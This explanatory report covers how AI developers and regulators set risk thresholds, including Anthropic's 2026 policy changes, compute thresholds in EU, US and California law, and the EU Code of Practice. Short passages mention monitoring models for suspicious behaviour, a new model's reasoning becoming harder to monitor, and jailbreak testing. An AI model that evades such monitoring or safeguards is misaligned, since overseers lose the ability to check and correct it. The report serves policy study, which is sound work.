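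Acting on expectations lets a company respond before test scores show that progress has doubled. By then, the research behind the tested models is finished, and the next models may already be in training. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models, say how much faster Anthropic expects them to make its research, or give a date. Another company with the same evidence could expect slower progress and conclude that it had not met its threshold.

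### What crossing the threshold changed

The determination did not stop Anthropic from training or releasing models. The company said it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Under the policy, Anthropic plans to respond to this threshold by keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to carry out ambitious security research, examine its models for signs of harmful goals, and improve its internal search for jailbreaks until it outperforms the outside experts who compete for its rewards. Some of this work was already under way, and Anthropic had announced the launch of the security projects in April.

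The policy also requires an outside review of any risk report that covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. The November determination does not clearly meet this condition, because Anthropic based it on future models and the company's overall pace, and had just said that its newest model did not cross the threshold. METR had already reviewed part of the August report, but the policy's wording leaves it unclear whether the next review is compulsory.

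Anthropic's 2025 rule made safeguards a condition of deployment, but the research threshold now works only as a trigger threshold. It still has some value because it committed Anthropic to monitoring its own rate of progress and gave METR a question to try to answer. However, crossing the "dramatic acceleration" threshold does not slow the acceleration.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the documentation for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the equivalent research thresholds, for automation and for acceleration, as not reached. This might reflect a real difference between the companies' models, or only a difference in how they define the thresholds.

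### Three ways to describe the same danger

Differences in wording also make it hard to compare companies on biological and cyber risks. The table paraphrases the main thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy and in the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could be catastrophic. A higher threshold covers models that can replace scarce, world-leading specialists | No threshold |
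| OpenAI | "High": gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. "Critical": enables experts to create highly dangerous new ones, or completes the work without people | "High": removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. "Critical": finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without people |
| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |

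None of these descriptions includes a number. Suppose a model raised the chance that a biology graduate could make a certain weapon from 1% to 3%. OpenAI would have to decide whether this help was "meaningful", and Anthropic whether it was "significant". Under Google DeepMind's wording, the number of people who try also matters. If ten people tried each year, the model would add one successful attack every five years on average, and the company would have to decide whether that harm was severe. All three could reach different verdicts on the same result without misreading their own policies.

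Anthropic rewrote its higher biological threshold in May 2026, in version 3.3. The March 2025 version covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. The current version covers models that a team with millions of dollars could use in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, allowing it to produce a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. This widens the threshold to include private teams as well as states, but might narrow it by excluding a model that greatly improved a team's chances without replacing the specialist.

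### Precautionary classification

Companies have sometimes dealt with this uncertainty by acting as though a model had crossed a threshold. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the version that reasons at length as "High" for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI defines that level as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it applied the corresponding safeguards.

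This approach reverses the usual burden of proof. Instead of adding safeguards only once tests show that a model is dangerous, the company adds them unless it can show that the model is not. Whether this is sensible depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If p is the probability that the model is past the threshold, precaution is worthwhile when:

p × cost of missing safeguards > (1 − p) × cost of needless safeguards

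If lacking necessary safeguards would be 20 times as bad as adding unnecessary ones, the company should add safeguards whenever p exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. It doesn't need definitive evidence of a crossing, or even to think one is likely.

The needless safeguards do some harm, because a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens will also block some researchers who study vaccines. The public also can't tell from a "High" label whether tests proved that a model had reached that level or nobody could rule it out. Anthropic found that its precautionary decisions gave it only a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act, since it could not show that the danger was real.

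Precaution also depends on how burdensome the safeguards are. Anthropic said it could implement its level 3 protections at a reasonable cost, and both companies were willing to adopt such measures without proof that they were needed. A company is less likely to err on the side of caution if that means years of security work or a halt to research. Precautionary classification has therefore worked best at the thresholds where a mistake burdens the developer least.

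### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models with strong hacking abilities but made very different decisions about access. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" for cybersecurity and made it widely available with additional safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did at least as well on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, and the other evidence suggested that it was more capable than GPT-5.5. Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold, but the company still restricted the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers did.

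The model that had crossed a threshold was therefore available to far more people than the model that had not. This partly supports relying on judgement. Anthropic had not written a rule for the situation, yet it acted more cautiously than OpenAI's rule required. If Anthropic had treated its list of thresholds as complete, it might have released the model to everyone.

But a company can lift a voluntary restriction whenever it chooses. Anthropic had no written condition that customers, rivals or regulators could consult to learn what evidence would lead it to widen access, and it had no obligation to treat the next model the same way. OpenAI's threshold was less restrictive in this case, but outsiders could at least hold the company to the safeguards it had promised.

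OpenAI's higher threshold had a stronger effect a few months later. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that in August the company paused parts of Astra's development after the model crossed the "Critical" cyber threshold. The pause is consistent with OpenAI's framework, which calls for safeguards at that level during development as well as before release. This is one of the few public cases in which a company's threshold appears to have interrupted its work, though the pause was partial and temporary, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra later in the year.

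### How the written policies scored

The differences between these companies reflect a wider problem with the written policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

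A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52%. Companies could therefore have made up much of the shortfall by copying one another, without new science. Almost all of them left their tolerance for risk vague and failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

These scores assess companies' documents, not their conduct. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview would not have raised its score, because its policy did not call for the restriction. A company could score well for a precise threshold that it later removed. The assessment also predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. But the missing pause conditions mattered, because outsiders would have needed them to predict what Anthropic would do in November 2026.

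### Promises that depend on rivals

Some of the policies make a company's caution depend on its competitors. Rivals' models can give OpenAI grounds to relax its requirements and Google DeepMind grounds to release a model, as noted in the discussion of marginal risk.

Anthropic's policy works the other way round, by listing the situations in which it would hold back. It promises to delay development and deployment in two of them:

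- It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It would then wait until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

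Suppose three companies are about to develop highly capable models, and two have excellent safeguards but the third is careless. Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay would apply, however dangerous its own model was, because Anthropic wouldn't clearly be in the lead and not all of its competitors would be safe. Uncertainty has the same effect, because both commitments require Anthropic to have clear or strong evidence, and companies keep much of the relevant information secret.

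The policy offers some protection in this situation, though it does not prevent Anthropic from going ahead. If Anthropic decides that the industry's risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it has to say so in its risk report and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, also have to approve the report. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider a pause even when neither promise applies.

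### Learning from experience or moving the goalposts

Anthropic says its revisions came from experience, and this is convincing for many of them. The sixfold margin was more precise than the tests could support, the threshold for a model's ability to copy itself proved a poor guide to danger, and the original definition of doubling was ambiguous. The company published each change, and some increased outside scrutiny. Since April 2026, for example, the trust has been able to demand an external review of a risk report.

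In July 2026 Anthropic made its research threshold harder to meet, and four months later it declared the threshold met anyway. It could probably have waited, since the measured acceleration was still disputed. The declaration is also evidence against the idea that Anthropic moves a threshold whenever a model gets close.

Critics can point to the timing of other changes. Anthropic relaxed its security standard the same month it first applied, and removed its threshold for entry-level research soon after saying it could hardly rule out that its models had reached it. But timing alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because a company learns most about a threshold, and has the strongest reason to weaken it, when its models approach it.

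Anthropic changed the definition of its threshold, but it also gave up the unconditional form of its rule that a model past the threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. Better measurement of danger would explain only the first change. Anthropic did not claim that the dangers had turned out to be smaller, and it still recommends the stricter safeguards to the industry as a whole. It argued that a company that paused alone would leave the field to developers with weaker protections.

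That argument may be right, but it concerns competition rather than measurement, and every leading developer could make it about the others. Because of it, the declaration of November 2026 was also much easier to make than it would have been under a rule that tied release to safeguards. Anthropic and the other signatories had made no exception for what their rivals might do when they promised at Seoul in 2024 to halt.

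## What happens when a law fixes the number?

A company can change its own threshold when a rival gets ahead or a model comes close to crossing it, but it can't change one set by statute. The clearest numbers legislators have set so far are compute thresholds. These are trigger thresholds, so a developer may still release a model that crosses one.

### Counting the operations

A developer can count training operations from its hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> in a week. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in just over five weeks. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

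A developer can also calculate the number from the model's design. For most language models, a good approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter, or weight, for each token: about two to process the token and four to learn from it. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, matching Epoch AI's figure. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so it already knows whether the model will cross a threshold.

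Outsiders often have to guess how much compute a model used. When a company publishes neither figure, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's test scores, and these estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. In one check, the method put the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B above the EU's threshold, at 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, when the true figure was below it, at 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A regulator therefore needs records from the developer or from the company that rented out the chips.

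The answer also depends on which operations count. The AI Act's preamble counts pre-training (the long first stage, on a huge body of text), the generation of synthetic training data, and fine-tuning. California's law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argued that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and that measuring every new version of a model would be burdensome.

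That advice is now outdated. In July 2025 xAI described the reinforcement learning behind Grok 4 as running "at pretraining scale". If a developer used 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for pre-training and the same number for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would exceed California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, but the pre-training alone would not.

### What crossing the threshold brings

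President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first of these thresholds, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company that planned to train a model above that threshold had to notify the US government, report how it protected the model's weights, and share the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

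In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The AI Act only presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, so the developer can argue that it does not. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

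California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, sets a compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and adds a second test based on revenue. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* explains that every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report before releasing a model, and that those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further obligations, including publishing a safety framework. The bill's text, reproduced by the law firm Sidley, also requires these larger companies to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

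New York's law also uses 10<sup>26</sup>. Illinois has since enacted its own law on frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk because the two are linked by a chain of imperfect correlations. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, a lower error tends to make the model more capable, and a more capable model tends to be riskier. Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Capability tests would then determine what safeguards each one needs.

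A first filter has to be easy to measure and available early, and compute does well on both counts. A developer knows how much compute a model will use before training it, whereas a capability test has to wait until the model exists. A cloud provider can confirm the amount without seeing the model or its training data. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate, on optimistic assumptions, that the hardware for a run costs about $7 million at 10<sup>25</sup> operations and $70 million at 10<sup>26</sup>, so a threshold at either level exempted most startups and universities in 2024.

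Other laws use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires a platform to assess its systemic risks once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU. A platform of that size could do a lot of damage if it were harmful, though its size doesn't prove that it is.

Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it gets a weaker model. This holds only for large cuts. A developer that planned a run of 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could stop at 0.99 × 10<sup>25</sup>, using 6% less compute, and have a model that is almost as good but falls outside the presumption.

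### The case against

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, an AI developer that also published a policy primer on the subject, *The Limits of Thresholds*. Cohere had a commercial interest in how governments decided which models to regulate, but most of the evidence is public and easy to check.

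The main objection is that the link between compute and capability keeps changing. Hooker found that the best score on a public leaderboard among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, and that some of these models easily beat much larger ones. Parameter count doesn't determine compute, because a small model can train on far more text, but at least one of Hooker's examples holds for compute too. Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B with about a fifth as many operations (7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> against 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, by the formula above). The example shows that the link is loose, but not how loose it is near 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because both models are below every general threshold in these laws.

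Hooker also pointed out that no government had explained its choice of 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup>. The compute figure is the same whether or not a developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A single threshold also treats different kinds of model unequally, since a model that covers many languages needs more compute than one that covers only English.

The American threshold for biology illustrates several of these problems. One model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold but didn't seem much riskier than earlier models. The threshold was lower than the general one but applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a developer could avoid it by keeping that data below half of the total.

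Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to what a threshold is for, and much of the disagreement is about this. Hooker's evidence is a strong objection to a law that treats every model below the threshold as safe, but a weaker one to a law that uses the threshold to decide whom to question first, provided that the law has some other way to reach risky models below the threshold.

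### Reasoning models

Both papers appeared shortly before OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Such models improve their answers by writing out long chains of reasoning. This takes extra compute for each question, which compute thresholds don't include.

Heim and Koessler allowed for improvements after pre-training, citing estimates that these could raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the upper figure, a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, half the EU's threshold, would perform like an unimproved model trained with 10<sup>26</sup>. They expected larger models to benefit at least as much, so the ranking of models would stay roughly the same. That is enough for a regulator who wants to find the most capable models, but not for one who worries about a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen,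 because the smaller model now has that ability too.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that compute spent answering questions "threatens to break this entire approach". It notes that a GPT-4-level model probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times the usual amount, because its performance would level off. But newer systems kept improving on one reasoning test as their compute grew 10,000-fold. A legislature could try to count this compute toward the threshold, but the total would then depend on how each customer used the model, which the developer can't know at release.

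The link has already weakened enough to affect measurement. Epoch AI doesn't use test scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because the scores may reflect compute used when the model runs.

### Distillation and efficient training

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a fifth of the EU's threshold, even if the teacher's training far exceeded it.

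The AI Act's rule on synthetic data closes part of this gap. If a teacher with 500 billion parameters generated all 10 trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, that would take another 10<sup>25</sup> operations and put the student over the threshold. If the teacher generated only a tenth of the tokens, the total would be 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, well below the threshold. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note from the law firm Fenwick, adds that staying below may not help the developer, because the Act also lets the Commission classify a model by its capabilities.

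Better designs also save compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. It was one of the strongest models of its time, yet its training compute was about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

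Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the regulator wants it to cover. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, while the largest training runs grow by a factor of four, the rate Heim and Koessler report. After two years, a regulator who started at 10<sup>25</sup> would have to lower the threshold to 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> to keep covering the same abilities, or raise it to 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> to keep covering only the largest models. These two thresholds differ by a factor of 144, and leaving the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> would achieve neither goal.

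### Fine-tuned models

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning a model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train it. Anyone who has the model's weights can fine-tune it to add specialist knowledge or weaken its refusals.

The European Commission issued guidelines in July 2025, about two weeks before the first duties took effect. Under these guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute would use 6 × 10<sup>23</sup>, about 3% of that threshold.

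The rule spares thousands of small companies that adapt models for their customers, and it would be hard to justify making each of them repeat the original developer's tests. But it measures the size of a modification rather than its effect. A company that used 1% of the compute to remove a model's safeguards would make the model much more dangerous without taking on the duties that go with such a model.

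### How many models are above each threshold

In mid-2024 only a handful of models exceeded 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and no company had reported one above 10<sup>26</sup>. The first model Epoch AI recorded above 10<sup>26</sup> was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Its list of models above 10<sup>25</sup>, which ends around mid-2025, has 33 entries, and Epoch AI could not rule out 22 more. The true number is certainly higher now.

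Two forecasts from spring 2025 cover the following years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected total spending on compute and divided it among models of different sizes based on past patterns. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projected the size of the largest training run and the number of models close to it. The ranges in the table are Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals and Epoch AI's low and high scenarios.

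| Date | Above 10<sup>25</sup> | Above 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, estimate (Kumar and Manning) | about 30 | 2 |
| Start of 2027, forecast (Epoch AI) | not given | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| End of 2028, forecast (Kumar and Manning) | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Start of 2030, forecast (Epoch AI) | not given | over 200 (61 to 528) |

By Kumar and Manning's central figures, the number of models above 10<sup>26</sup> doubles about every eight months, and the number above 10<sup>25</sup> about every 18 months. Neither count matches the number a law would cover. The counts include some models available only in China, where American and European rules don't apply. But Epoch AI also counts all the versions built on one training run as a single model, and a regulator might count them separately.

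Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold. A law covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year, with little change up to 2028. Hooker proposed a similar threshold, set each year at a percentile of that year's models and preferably based on several measures rather than compute alone.

A moving threshold keeps a regulator's workload steady, but it can exempt a model from scrutiny for reasons unrelated to safety. If the largest run took 10<sup>27</sup> operations, the law would cover a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Once a rival completed a run of 10<sup>28</sup>, a new model trained with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> would fall outside the law, although it would be just as dangerous as the earlier one.

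### Who can change the number

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant advances. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Heim and Koessler think the reference to hardware may be a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more companies train models with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but they don't make a model trained with that many operations any more capable.

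The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, abilities and number of users. Reaching 10,000 registered business users in the EU creates a presumption that a model has a high impact on the market. A developer must wait at least six months after the decision to ask for a reassessment, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. This power is the Act's best answer to Hooker because it lets the Commission designate a distilled or unusually efficient model without lowering the threshold for everyone.

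California's legislators considered giving the state's Attorney General a similar power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covered. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they dropped this power to address opponents' concerns, and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. Instead, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, and the legislature decides whether to make them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

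| Law | Means of updating | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | The Secretary of Commerce could redefine the threshold | None; the power ended when Trump revoked the order |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can amend the threshold | No amendment appears to have followed |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can designate models below it | No designation appears to have followed |
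| EU AI Act | The Commission can issue guidelines | Issued in July 2025, including the one-third rule |
| California's SB 53 | Yearly recommendations to the legislature | First set due by 1 January 2027 |

As preparatory work, the Commission's research centre has published six studies that bear on how the Act regulates general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*. But the EU's threshold is still the one that legislators agreed in December 2023, when GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, was among the largest models.

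California may come to rely less on its threshold. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and deployment. If the legislature adopted that wording literally, a developer could no longer avoid every duty by staying below 10<sup>26</sup>.

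### The dispute of 2026

In October 2026, a federal bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked it in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks added at the end of November that the threshold was about one-hundredth of the 10<sup>27</sup> operations of leading models, and that compliance costs could give richer laboratories an advantage.

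Sacks is right that 10<sup>25</sup> no longer marks the frontier, and the cost of reaching that number is falling. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of computing power per dollar about every two years. At that rate, the run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost less than $2 million by the end of 2028, which many startups could afford.

The claim about "most of Silicon Valley" is harder to support. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, including Google, Meta, Nvidia, Huawei and ByteDance. Kumar and Manning forecast 165 models by the end of 2028, but that count is worldwide, and large companies release several models each. Most AI startups build on other companies' models, so the bill would cover many of them only if it also applied to modest modifications.

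The opposite complaint is that compute thresholds miss dangerous models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that California's threshold did not capture DeepSeek's latest models, although they were far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models in US government tests. Those models were built on DeepSeek-V3, so the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold that Sacks considers too low would probably have missed them too. Including them would have required a threshold of about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which would also have covered many harmless models and smaller companies.

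California's revenue test protects small developers more directly than a higher compute threshold would, because revenue indicates whether a company can afford the work. But a young company can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it has $500 million in sales, and until then it would have only the lighter duties.

How low a threshold should go also depends on what it triggers. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. A startup that crossed 10<sup>25</sup> operations could send a notification and run a standard set of tests at little cost compared with the training run. Yearly outside audits or security against foreign intelligence services could cost it more than the model did, and a legislature would need better evidence of danger than a count of operations to require them.

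## What happens when a law sets the goal and leaves the number to others?

Compute is easy to measure but a weak guide to danger, and legislators have rarely tried to set a better number themselves. More often they state a goal, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leave others to choose the number. For hiring tools and other high-risk systems, the EU relies on committees that write technical standards. For the most capable models, the EU and California let each developer write its own thresholds, with oversight from a public authority. The US and UK governments have also encouraged companies to help write shared, voluntary standards.

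### Europe's standards for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it serves a sensitive purpose, such as hiring or marking exams, or if it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device. These systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness (the ability to keep working despite errors or unusual inputs). The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance and declare its accuracy in the instructions. The Act gives no values for the thresholds or for the required levels of accuracy and robustness.

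Harmonised standards are meant to supply the technical detail. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the system meets the matching legal requirement unless they can show otherwise. A provider may ignore the standard, but it must then prove another way that its system complies.

The European Commission first sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI divides the work among groups of experts, whom the national bodies nominate. The national bodies comment and vote on each draft. The Commission then checks the finished text and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it legal effect.

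Most of the experts are volunteers whose employers pay for their time, which favours large companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. These members know how the systems work, and a committee of outsiders might not. But an acceptable error rate for a hiring tool also depends on how much weight to give an employer's costs against the interests of rejected applicants, and few committee members represent those applicants.

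The public also finds it hard to follow the committee's work. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Why the standards ran late

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, published that month, with the others still in development.

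The first deadline was never realistic. It gave the committee less than two years, but European standards take six years on average, according to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The committee also began work before the AI Act was finished. The Act's final text appeared 14 months after the Commission's request.

In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing the missing standards as one reason. The rules for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. If an employer buys a hiring tool in December 2026, the Act will therefore not require the provider to make it appropriately accurate until a year later.

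Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has mainly gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thought it demanded too little could criticize the delay for the same reason, since postponing the deadline does not clarify what "appropriate" means.

### Do the standards contain numbers?

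No harmonised standard published so far sets a minimum score for accuracy or robustness. The one published in October covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to design, test and monitor its systems. In its original request, the Commission asked for ways to measure accuracy and for specifications that would let providers declare it, but not for minimum scores.

A single minimum value would be hard to justify because the same standards have to cover very different systems. An error rate of 5% might be tolerable in software that sorts job applications for a person to read, but not in software that helps control a surgical robot. The unfinished standards could include values for narrower uses, but they are more likely to set out how to choose a value, test against it and document the reasons.

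A standard that specifies how to measure errors would still be useful, even if it didn't set an acceptable error rate. If two companies sold exam-marking software with declared error rates of 2% and 6%, a school could compare the figures only if both companies had measured errors in the same way. But both products might comply with the standard, and the provider would be the first to judge whether 6% was good enough. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the official assessment itself, and national authorities may or may not check afterwards.

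In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time to develop a standard from six years to four and setting clearer deadlines. It also wants to clarify when it may use "common specifications", which it adopts itself when no standard is ready. The Commission could therefore end up choosing values that the committees had not chosen.

The European Parliament notes that, by October, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. If it requested them now and the work took four years, they would be ready at the end of 2030, and any test score chosen at the start would be long out of date.

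### The EU Code of Practice

The Commission points developers of general-purpose models to a voluntary Code of Practice in place of standards. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, while Meta refused to sign any of the Code.

The safety chapter covers systemic risks from the most capable models, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. For each of these, a signatory must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its current model has not reached. The signatory must explain which tiers it considers acceptable and why, and leave a safety margin in case its tests are wrong. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

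On paper, this is a complete acceptance threshold, with a quantity, a procedure, a value and a consequence. It is stricter than the policies that only promise extra safeguards, but the company chooses the value and is the first to judge whether a model has crossed it.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to question that judgement. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the Code helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but the European Parliament points out that only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity. The AI Office therefore doesn't have to accept a company's criteria just because they were written in line with the Code.

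The AI Office may still find companies' choices hard to challenge. Martino Lena (2026) observes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Code requires companies to justify their acceptance criteria but lets them decide what counts as adequate justification. Some of the most important choices also look like technical details. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, the model sometimes refused a dangerous task. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task.

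How testers count refusals can decide which side of a threshold a model falls on. Suppose testers give a model 100 tasks, of which it completes 30, fails 50 and refuses 20, and the company's next risk tier begins at a success rate of 40%. If refusals count as failures, the rate is 30%. If the testers leave them out, it is 37.5%. If refusals count as successes, as they do under OpenAI's method, the rate is 50%, and only then does the model reach the tier. OpenAI chose the cautious option and disclosed it, but Martino Lena notes that nothing compelled the company to present this as a choice rather than as part of the method.

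Other choices have no technical answer. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment (its trained tendency to act as people intend). Better tests could show how much monitoring had deteriorated, but not how much deterioration was acceptable. Martino Lena suggests that the AI Office publish a list of where such judgements arise and require every company to explain each decision. The Office could then see which companies were outliers without setting the values itself.

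The AI Office has begun by asking companies questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had, whether these affected the EU and what they had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The answers may reveal weak safeguards, but none of the reported questions directly tests whether a company set its acceptable level of risk too high.

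An open letter described in the same newsletter urges the EU to be ready to run its own evaluations, impose fines and remove models from the market. The Future Society, Pour Demain and the other organisations behind the letter warn that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Otherwise, a company could report a 35% success rate on a test, just below its own limit of 40%, and the AI Office might have no independent result to compare it with.

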